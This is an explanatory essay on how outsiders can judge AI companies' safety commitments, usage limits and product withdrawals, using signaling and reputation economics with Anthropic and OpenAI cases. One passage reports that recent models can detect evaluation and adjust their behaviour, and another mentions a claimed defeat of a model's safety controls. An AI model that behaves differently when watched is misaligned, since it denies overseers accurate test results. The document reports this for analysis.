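# Safety commitments, reputation and trust in competition between AI companies

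## What AI companies promise, refuse and withdraw

The companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence also set many of the rules for it. They publish policies that set out which safeguards are required for which dangerous abilities in a model, forbid customers to use their models for certain purposes, and sometimes delay or withdraw products. Governments have begun to legislate, but much of this remains the companies' own choice. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the US regulation of medical devices. Rost considered the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, but included them because they are the governance that actually operates for the most capable systems.

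Outsiders have to decide how much weight to give an AI company's promise or refusal. The same act can look like conscience to one observer and marketing to another, and sometimes a government has ordered it.

### What outsiders cannot see

A buyer can judge some qualities of an AI model by using it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insurers as overseers of AI, describes the everyday reliability of consumer products as fairly transparent, because benchmarks for how often a model makes things up are easy to find and reviewers document faulty code at length. But a careless company's model may draft emails as well as a careful company's, so ordinary use does not show whether the developer checked if the model could help with biological weapons, or what managers did when a test went badly.

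Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, including what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the models did on internal tests. Much of this stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent audits of AI companies but accepts that many details should remain confidential, partly because a published account of a safeguard can help people break it. Secrecy also means that someone reading a company's test results usually cannot tell the exact conditions of the test, or whether the company softened or left out bad findings. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of safety testing, calls a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproducibly check it.

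Economists call a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Suppose two companies charge the same price, but one spends an extra $200 million a year on testing and security. If customers can't tell the two apart, the careful company can't charge more for its care and ends each year $200 million behind. Brundage and colleagues expect this to happen in AI without outside verification, because less cautious developers can make claims similar to those of responsible ones while spending less.

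Voluntary disclosure tends to stop before every company has published its record. In theory, the company with the best record publishes it, the second-best publishes to avoid being grouped with the rest, and this "unraveling" continues until silence counts as an admission of a bad record. But *When Life Gives You AI* reports that when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of good products disclosed and makers of bad ones often did not. Mandatory labels then changed what people bought, which suggests that shoppers had not been assuming the worst about unlabeled brands.

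AI companies do not seem to be competing to prove their quality through disclosure either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on how much they make public, found an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 of 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index interprets this as a sign that the five have reason to avoid a bad score but not to stand out with a very good one. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so a low score partly reflects reluctance to take part, but one would not expect such reluctance from companies trying to prove their quality.

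Even without secrecy, a company can make a safety claim in good faith and be wrong, because developers do not fully know how safe their own models are. Recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, and Rost points out that full access to a model's internals and training records does not solve this. In the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

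### Commitments, usage limits and product decisions

Since outsiders can't inspect the care itself, they go by what a company says and does. Three kinds of act matter most.

A **public commitment** is a statement of what a company will or won't do in future. The most detailed are safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic first issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By the end of May 2026 the policy had gone through eight versions, four of them in 2026, including a complete rewrite that dropped an earlier pledge to pause. In its change log, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and the new version lengthened the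 interval between evaluations from three months to six. This can be read as honest housekeeping, but it also shows that Anthropic amends its own commitments.

Some commitments are much vaguer. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, where it had no legal force.

A **usage limit** is a rule about what customers may do with a model, and a company's usage policy is the full set of these rules. For example, Anthropic refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that this refusal led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Unlike a commitment, a usage limit forbids something that a customer wants to do. An observer learns very little about a company from a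 limit that no customer ever asks it to lift.

A **product decision** here means a choice to delay a model, offer it only to selected customers, withhold it altogether, or withdraw a product. A product withdrawal means removing, restricting or rolling back something already available. For example, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all customers on June 12, 2026, three days after launching it as its most powerful public model.

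Promises, refusals and withdrawals tend to cost a company money at different times. Publishing a framework costs little at first, but the company loses money later if it has to honor it. A usage limit costs whatever the refused customers would have paid. A withdrawal is public and costs revenue immediately.

### Who makes the promises and who listens

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells mainly to businesses and listed its shares in November 2026. Google develops its Gemini models in its Google DeepMind division and builds them into its search engine and office software. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became prominent in AI with Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Microsoft sells its Copilot AI assistants and is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, now part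 of the rocket company SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok. The best-known Chinese developers include the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot and the e-commerce group Alibaba. All three have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of leading models.

Publishing a model's weights changes which promises a company can keep. Once people have copied the model onto their own machines, the developer can't recall it or watch what they do with it, so usage limits are hard to enforce and withdrawing the model has almost no effect. Before publishing, the developer can still test the model carefully and decide not to release it. Some companies that publish their weights are also open about their testing, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 in the transparency index.

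At least five audiences follow all this, and each can reward or punish a company in its own way.

- **Users** can switch to another chatbot. They start out wary: most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.
- **Business customers** sign contracts and can demand terms. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its quarrel with the Pentagon might lead customers to put off buying or to ask for extra contractual protection.
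- **Employees** see more than any other audience and can complain or leave. Anthropic has a policy for staff who want to report suspected breaches of its safety framework, and in 2026 added a way to ask about one informally.
- **Investors** want to know what safety will cost them. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand, and in the same breath advises investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit income from the best models.
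- **Regulators** and other officials can compel. They can also take offense, and Anthropic listed "political backlash" over its views on safety among the risks to its business, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports.

These audiences want different things, and a company has to address them all at once. Two informed readers, for example, had nearly opposite impressions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever to come from a company going public, including a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely, thought it played the danger down and, to sound like a normal company, understated Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (*Anthropic Files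 Its S-1*, 2026). The two judgments are compatible, because Nolan was comparing the document with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Neither comparison reveals what the company's leaders believe. A prospectus is poor evidence of that, since a company that warns investors of a risk is also protecting itself against later lawsuits.

### Principle, profit and compulsion

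A **principled refusal** is a decision to decline business, a use or a release for a stated ethical or safety reason. **Commercial discipline** is choosing what to sell, limit or close based on expected profit, cost and scarce computing power. A company's reason for acting is separate from the act's effect on its profits. Either kind of decision can raise or lower profits, so an act that turns out to make money can still have been principled, though people often talk as if it couldn't. The examples in the table are invented.

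| | The act raises profit | The act lowers profit |
|---|---|---|
| **An ethical or safety reason drives the decision** | *Principled and profitable.* A company bans malware-writing out of concern for the victims, and banks come to prefer it as a supplier. | *Principled and costly.* A company turns down a surveillance contract, and nothing makes up for the lost income. |
| **No such reason drives it** | *Purely commercial.* A company closes a free image tool to save scarce chips for paying customers. | *Neither.* A company closes a popular feature because its managers misjudged demand. |

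Outsiders can see what a company did and can often make a fair guess at whether it gained or lost money by it (the table's columns). The company's motive (the rows) is harder to judge, because every company in the table could issue the same press release about responsibility, including the one that was short of chips. The financial effect is also uncertain because it depends on the period measured. A refused contract loses money this year but may bring in cautious customers for a decade. Motives can also be mixed. Managers who ban malware-writing may care about the victims and also know that the ban appeals to banks. If both are true, there may be no good answer to which reason is the "real" one, and it is more useful to ask whether they would have imposed the ban if it had lost them money.

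Acts over which a company had little choice, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5, don't belong in the table. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The company shut out Americans too because sorting customers by nationality on a shared cloud service was impractical, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

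A company withdrew a powerful model under a government order three days after launch, just after a stranger claimed online to have defeated its safety controls. Someone unaware of the order might well have credited the company with caution, but few people made that mistake because the order was public. When governments apply pressure privately, it is much harder to tell whether a company acted voluntarily.

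### Two questions

The rest of the subject comes down to two questions: what can an observer learn from such acts, and what makes the promises hold?

Whether a company keeps a promise that has become expensive depends partly on who inside it has the power to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to weigh the public good alongside their shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that duty and describes a trust of financially disinterested outsiders that can elect a majority of the board. Experts told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that such arrangements leave a company wide leeway to decide what counts as benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also wonders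 whether American companies will loosen their models' restrictions as Chinese competitors offer models with fewer.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) examines who could enforce Anthropic's arrangements. Under the safety framework, the chief executive and one designated officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses. Outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes continuously for a year and keep holding that much throughout the lawsuit. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

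Sharma advises boards to have the finance chief work out, before they approve any launch, what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, customer contracts and executive pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the company can't afford to use the safeguard it has advertised.

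## When a costly refusal reveals a company's intentions

Outsiders who cannot see a company's motives can still learn about them from its choices, if a company with other motives would have chosen differently. Economists call such a choice a signal. They developed the theory for job applicants, and political scientists later applied it to governments that threaten war. The theory gives a fairly exact condition for when turning down business is evidence of principle, and a company can lose money by refusing without meeting that condition.

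### What free statements can convey

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make, whether or not it is true. A company's assurance that it takes safety seriously is cheap talk, but it can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose report leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. The sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range contains the truth. The receiver can learn more when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

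As an invented example, suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the score. Customers want their trust in the model to match its safety. The developer wants them to trust it 10 points more than that, but no more, because customers who trust a model far too much end up suing. Customers can't rely on an exact figure from the developer, since a developer whose model scores 50 would say "60".

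Developers can still convey some information with two vague words. If those below 30 say "risky" and those above 30 say "safe", customers respond with trust of 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 30 would like trust of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Every other developer does better with the word for its own range. The words are truthful, but "safe" covers everything from 30 to 100. If developers want 25 or more points of undeserved trust, even these two words carry no information.

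Something similar happened on an online hiring platform described by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. Workers could mark themselves as available for more than 30 hours a week for free. At first the label was informative, and workers who used it got more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers had chosen it, regardless of how busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than those who claimed limited availability.

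### Costs that fall unequally

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an employer can learn about workers from what they do when what they say is uninformative. In the paper's example, productive workers are worth 2 to the employer and less productive ones are worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but an amount *y* of it costs the productive workers *y*/2 and the others *y*.

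Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker won't get the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, that is, if *y\** is above 1. A productive worker will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. So with any requirement between 1 and 2, only the productive workers get the education.

Economists call this outcome **separating**, because the two types act differently. In a **pooling** outcome they act alike, so the observer learns nothing from the act. Spence found that pooling can also last. If half the workers are productive and the employer assumes that anyone without a small qualification (a *y\** below 0.5) is unproductive, everyone gets the qualification. It remains a job requirement even though it doesn't help the employer tell productive workers from unproductive ones.

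Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal, education, costs less for more productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, employers couldn't use it to tell workers apart, however expensive it was. Similarly, how strongly a refusal indicates a company's conviction depends on how much more it would have cost a company without that conviction, though people often treat the total cost as the measure. A company can reveal its values by acting on them even if it doesn't intend to signal anything, just as Spence's workers simply get the education if its benefit to them exceeds its cost.

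### A refused contract

Suppose a government offers an AI company a surveillance contract worth $200 million in profit. A sincere company thinks the work would do harm and values avoiding that harm at $150 million, so refusing costs it a net $50 million. An insincere company doesn't care about the harm, so refusing costs it the full $200 million. Either company would also gain trust from customers and recruits by refusing, and *B* is the money value of that trust.

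The refusal separates the two companies if *B* is greater than the sincere company's net cost of $50 million but less than the insincere company's net cost of $200 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Trust gained (*B*) | Sincere company | Insincere company | What a refusal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Accepts (refusing would lose 20) | Accepts (refusing would lose 170) | Neither company refuses |
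| 120 | Refuses (gains 70) | Accepts (refusing would lose 80) | The company is sincere |
| 300 | Refuses (gains 250) | Refuses (gains 100) | Nothing |

In the last row, the refusal wins $300 million of new business and both companies refuse. A popular refusal is therefore weaker evidence of principle than an unpopular one. An observer should think about as well of the popular refuser as before, and shouldn't conclude that it is a fraud. At the other extreme, a company that refuses with no prospect of reward must value the avoided harm at more than the contract is worth.

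Some new customers may simply want a supplier that does no surveillance work, whatever its motives, and their $300 million will be available even if every company refuses. Others pay for good character, and they will pay less once they notice that insincere companies also refuse. Suppose half of all companies are sincere, and a company earns $300 million more if customers are certain it is sincere than if they are certain it is not. If every company refused, customers would see a 50% chance that a refuser was sincere, and refusing would bring in only $150 million. That is too little for an insincere company, so some of them would go back to accepting. They would stop switching when half the insincere companies refuse. Two-thirds of refusers are then sincere, so refusing brings in $200 million, and an insincere company does equally well either way. Seeing a refusal then raises an observer's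 estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to 67%, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

The example also assumes that the contract is worth the same to both companies. In practice, a company short of computing power could sell the same chips to other customers and might lose only $80 million by refusing. With *B* at 120, it would refuse even if it had no principles, and outsiders who knew only the contract's published value would give it too much credit.

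Accepting a contract doesn't prove indifference either. If the contract were worth $400 million, refusing would have a net cost of $250 million for the sincere company, and it would accept. It may also accept because of competition. If a rival will do the surveillance anyway, refusing prevents little harm, which the sincere company might value at $20 million. The net cost of refusing is then $180 million, and with *B* at 120 the company accepts. A company that objects to doing the work itself, whoever else might do it, would still refuse.

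### Paying now, later or only on failure

Refusing the contract costs the company money whatever it does afterwards, but a company can also make a commitment that costs it money only if it breaks its word. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, drew this distinction for governments. Leaders can "sink costs" by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops, or "tie their hands" by making a public threat or commitment that voters will punish them for not carrying out.

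Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these two cases differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of costly signal. In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied them to AI in a policy brief, *Decoding Intentions*. The examples here adapt the brief's suggestions to a single company.

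| Type | When the company pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | It publicly promises to test every model before release |
| **Sunk costs** | Now | No | It builds a large testing facility |
| **Installment costs** | Later, often in stages | No | It commits to years of outside verification of its systems |
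| **Reducible costs** | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the money by following through | It invests in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tied-hands signals well but sunk-cost signals poorly, because a company that builds a testing facility and then ignores the results has spent the same money as one that acts on them.

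A promise constrains a company only to the extent that others will notice and punish a breach. Google's "Don't Be Evil" was too vague for anyone to say exactly when the company had broken it. A safety framework with dates and thresholds is easier to check, but the company that wrote it can also change it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

For the other three types, the question is again whether an insincere company would lose more by the act than a sincere one. A testing facility is weak evidence of sincerity because it also helps a developer find faults that would annoy customers, which any developer wants to do. Outside verification is better evidence if the verifiers can publish what they find, because a company with something to hide then risks exposure as well as the fee. Research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) helps with both safety and ordinary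 debugging. An insincere company would still benefit from the debugging, so it would recover some of its spending.

Quek also tested how people judge the four types of signal. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each person saw one type of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly", and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a low cost was no more convincing than none, while a high cost was clearly more convincing. Only reducible costs were persuasive even when low. If people judge companies in the same way, small sacrifices will do little to convince them. But the experiment measured strangers' opinions of an imaginary war, and what people find credible may not be what deserves belief. In an earlier game experiment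 by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without it.

Real acts usually mix the types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in a model with both effects, although models with only one of them had ruled it out. Similarly, a large investment in testing costs money but may also help a company sell to cautious customers, and a company with no interest in safety might make the investment for that reason.

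### The delayed release of Claude

The best-known case study in *Decoding Intentions* is about Anthropic. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic had an early version of Claude and chose not to release it. The brief treated this as a signal of restraint. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch appeared to set off. The brief classed what Anthropic gave up by waiting as an installment cost.

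Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the same explanation. On a podcast that NDTV covered in February 2026, he said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he also said the decision to hold back had a clear business cost, because it lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

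This is one party's account, given more than three years later, and it measures the lost lead with hindsight. What a choice reveals depends on what the company expected to lose when it made it. Before ChatGPT, no chatbot of this kind had attracted a mass audience, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less than it did. A young company with an unpolished product and limited computing power might also have waited for purely commercial reasons. But most of the public had never heard of Claude in 2022, so holding it back would have earned Anthropic little praise. With *B* that low, a company indifferent to safety would have had no reason to pretend to be cautious. The praise came later, and Anthropic now has an interest in retelling the story.

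Quek separates installment costs that the sender can't escape from those it can stop incurring, and says the second kind may need some way of tying hands to be credible. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was of the second kind. The company could have ended the delay on any day, so each month of waiting gave outsiders evidence about that month but didn't assure them that the delay would continue.

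On balance, the delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic cared about a race. The evidence would be stronger if there were records from 2022 of what the company's managers thought they were giving up.

### The quarrel at OpenAI

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. The brief criticized the hype around ChatGPT and praised a competitor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Toner to discuss it a few weeks before the board fired him in November 2023. Futurism, drawing on the New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded Toner in an email and said the brief put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, also drawing on the Times, adds that he tried to have her removed from the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived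 ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a claim from a New Yorker source that Altman played board members against one another to get her removed.

The board dismissed Altman instead. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and he returned within five days. Toner resigned, and Fortune (2024) reports that of the four directors who had acted against Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on.

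It's unclear how much of this the paper caused. The Decoder considered Altman's criticism of the paper one of the main reasons for the firing, at least from Toner's perspective. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority he could use to appoint friendly directors. In May 2024 Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, a much broader complaint than a dispute over one paper.

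Altman's reported objection to the paper shows that he thought it mattered how outsiders read safety signals, whatever part the paper played in his firing. A regulator was investigating OpenAI, and one of the company's directors had told policymakers in print that a rival's conduct was more reassuring. By the paper's own logic, that comparison was more believable than praise for OpenAI would have been, because a director normally has reasons to speak well of the company.

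### How signals lose their meaning

Once an act earns a reward, people start doing it for the reward. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) gives the example of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. If customers begin to reward AI companies for refusing military work, some companies that would never have been offered military contracts will announce that they refuse them. The same announcement that once distinguished companies by their intentions may therefore reveal nothing a few years later.

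Some signals are harder to fake than others. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a weak gazelle can't make the leap. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs can have the same colors. Rosenstock considers published ethical principles closer to the frog's colors, which are easier to fake. The people who write the principles may be sincere, but the document is useless for predicting what the company will do unless something inside the company or its market makes it follow them.

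Small deceptions last longer than big ones because they are harder to notice. A shop that sells two kilograms of rice as five soon loses its customers, but a seller who measures in "bushels" can shrink the bushel a little each year. Many terms in safety promises can be redefined in the same way. A company that rules out "mass surveillance" can later narrow its definition of "mass" without withdrawing the promise. Rosenstock also describes companies that publish a good score on one measure and omit bad scores on related ones, a practice so common that people seldom call it deception.

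Observers can also misread honest acts. Companies can't choose which of their acts others treat as signals, and the same act can mean different things to an employee, a competitor and a regulator. A company that delays a model because of a software fault may get credit for caution. In its *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official who sees a firm give up a large contract may assume that the firm made a painful sacrifice, even though its managers had already decided that the customer wasn't worth the trouble.

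### When insincere companies gain more from trust

So far *B* has been the same for both companies, but often it will differ, because a company that plans to break its promise can exploit the trust it has won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyzes the extreme case of how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that sunk and installment costs would work poorly. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being left alone while it builds its strength, so it will accept any cost that a restrained state would accept.

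Companies face a milder version of the problem. Suppose again that trust is worth $120 million to both companies, but the insincere one also plans to take up surveillance work quietly in two years, once attention has moved on, and expects to make $100 million from it. Being trusted is now worth $220 million to that company, more than the $200 million contract it gives up by refusing. So it refuses today too, and nobody can tell the two companies apart until it breaks its promise.

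A deposit could restore the difference. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the state kept its commitment. This is a reducible cost. If both companies must deposit $150 million when they refuse, the insincere one would forfeit $150 million to gain $100 million from breaking its promise, so it drops the plan. Being trusted is then worth only $120 million to it again, and it takes the original contract. The sincere company gets its deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. However, the deposit has to be larger than the profit from breaking the promise, and in a fast-growing industry nobody can be sure what that profit will be. A sum that looks huge today may be trivial to an actor that has since become far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem.

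Their second difficulty, "type shift", is that the sender itself can change. Signaling models usually assume that a sincere party stays sincere, but governments replace officials, and officials change their minds. The same is true of companies. Anthropic was a small private start-up when it chose to delay in 2022, but by the end of 2026 it had public shareholders. Even if the delay perfectly revealed what its managers wanted at the time, it is weaker evidence about what the company will do now. New signals help, as do repeated dealings in which a company has a reputation to lose.

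Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about cases where the other side is unsure what to believe. A rival government that already doubts it is in danger may need only a little more reassurance to decide against war. Most of a company's customers are in a similar position. When a bank is choosing between two chatbots, a refusal that raises its estimate of the chance that one developer is sincere from 50% to 67% could decide the choice, even without proof that either developer is sincere.

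The most reassuring step would be to make the forbidden act impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, and one version is an AI system that lacks a dangerous ability or reliably refuses to use it. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Outsiders would also need to be sure that the developer had no secret, unrestricted system.

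## How reputation makes a promise worth keeping

The benefit of being trusted arrives over years, although the surveillance example counted all of it on the day the company refused the contract. A bank that believes an AI company's promises renews its subscription each year, and it can stop as soon as it learns that the company broke one. Because the company could lose those later payments, it has a reason to keep its word even if no court would enforce the promise and its managers have no principles.

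### What customers pay for trust

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when reputation gives a firm enough reason to keep its promises. They assumed that managers care only about money, that no court enforces contracts, and that buyers can't judge quality before they buy. They also assumed that buyers tell each other everything afterwards, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

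Even if every buyer hears when a firm cheats, that alone doesn't protect them. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, an honest firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It earns more by selling shoddy goods once at the price of good ones. Buyers foresee this and pay only the price of shoddy goods, so nobody makes good ones. Firms keep their promises only if the price of a good product stays far enough above its cost to make customers worth keeping. Klein and Leffler compare the difference to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest treatment.

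A company's **trust premium** is the extra profit it earns in each period because others believe its promises. The premium can come from having more customers as well as from higher prices. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that firms with better products have more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. An AI company might also earn its premium from customers who would otherwise withhold confidential data from its models.

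Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that the premium also repays firms for building a reputation. A newcomer has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers have seen their quality, and the later premium only makes up for those early losses.

Price competition can weaken safety promises even if managers' values don't change. If free models with published weights push the price of AI services toward the cost of providing them, a trusted developer makes less profit from its reputation and so has less to lose by breaking its safety promises.

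A logo or an advertising campaign becomes worthless if customers desert the firm, so Klein and Leffler treat spending on a brand as collateral. A company that has spent heavily on a reputation for caution, as Anthropic has, would lose that investment if customers caught it being careless.

### The condition for keeping a promise

Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a promise, *P* its trust premium per period, and *q* the chance that others catch the breach. Let δ (delta) be the weight the company puts on the next period, so that with δ = 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

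A company that is caught loses *P* in the next period, which is worth δ*P* today, then δ²*P* for the period after that, and so on. These losses add up to δ*P*/(1 − δ). They occur only if someone notices, so the company keeps its promise if

***G* ≤ *q* × δ*P*/(1 − δ)**

The same condition applies to a company that plans to keep breaking the promise until someone catches it, because it faces the same choice after each unnoticed breach.

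Suppose a company earns a trust premium of $10 million a year and could gain $50 million by quietly dropping a promised safeguard. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Breaches that others notice (*q*) | Expected loss from a breach | Does the company drop the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All | 90 | No |
| 0.9 | One in five | 18 | Yes |
| 0.5 | All | 10 | Yes |

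If others always notice, a premium of less than $6 million a year would deter this breach. If they notice only one breach in five, the premium would have to be almost $28 million a year.

The table assumes that the premium never changes. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future business to lose. If the $10 million premium grew by 5% a year, the loss in the first row would rise from 90 to about 172. If rivals' price cuts shrank the premium by 10% a year, the loss would fall to about 43, and the company would drop the safeguard even though customers were certain to find out. Fast growth in AI should therefore help keep companies to their promises, unless the gains from cheating grow just as fast.

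### Breaches that are hard to see

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the 1983 article, reached an equivalent condition for product quality. It gives safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after buying the product.

Slow discovery has a similar effect. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag. Suppose the company saves $50 million every year by skipping tests. If customers find out after one year, it gains $50 million and loses future premiums worth $90 million today. If they find out after two years, it gains $95 million in today's money ($50 million now and $45 million next year) and loses premiums worth only $81 million today, so skipping tests is profitable even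 though customers are certain to find out.

One company may therefore reliably keep some promises and break others. Customers would soon notice if a developer put advertisements in a chatbot it had promised to keep ad-free, but they would probably not notice if it ran only half of the internal tests it had promised. A good record on promises that customers can check is weak evidence that a company keeps the ones they can't. Measuring compliance doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can count only the breaches that come to light.

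Principle also matters most when outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its promise. A company that values keeping its word for its own sake has more to lose by breaking it. The company in the table keeps the safeguard regardless of principle if others notice every breach, but if they notice only one in five, it does so only if it values keeping its word at $32 million or more. Unfortunately, this means that outsiders are least able to observe a company's conduct when it would tell them most about the company's character.

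Shapiro found that a legal minimum standard makes reputation work better, because it limits how far a firm can cut quality. If banning the worst shortcuts reduced the gain from breaking the promise from $50 million to $15 million, the expected loss of $18 million would be enough to deter the breach, even with four in five breaches going unnoticed. The same analysis implies that a stricter minimum costs firms with good reputations money, since buyers no longer need to pay them as much to stay honest.

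### When a decisive prize is near

A low δ usually suggests impatience or a shortage of cash, but a patient, well-funded company can also act as if its δ were low when it expects the competition to end soon. Suppose its managers think that each year there is some chance that one company will build an AI system powerful enough to end the race. The trust premium would then be worth nothing, because the winner would no longer need anyone's trust and the losers would have no customers. The managers should therefore multiply δ by the chance that the race will still be going next year.

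With δ = 0.9 and a 10% chance each year that the race ends, the effective weight on next year is 0.81. The expected loss from a breach that others are sure to notice then falls from 90 to about 43, which is too little to deter a breach worth 50. If the chance of the race ending is 44% a year, the effective weight is about 0.5 and the expected loss is about 10.

The prize can also make cheating more profitable. If winning is worth $1 billion and skipping some tests raises the company's chance of winning by five percentage points, the prize adds $50 million to the expected gain from skipping them. The prize can have these effects even if it isn't real, as long as the managers believe in it.

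The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a company can win without being trusted. If governments or large customers decide who may deploy the most powerful systems, a company might need its reputation to win, and the prize would then be a reason to keep its promises. A company that expects to win by technical superiority alone does not have this reason.

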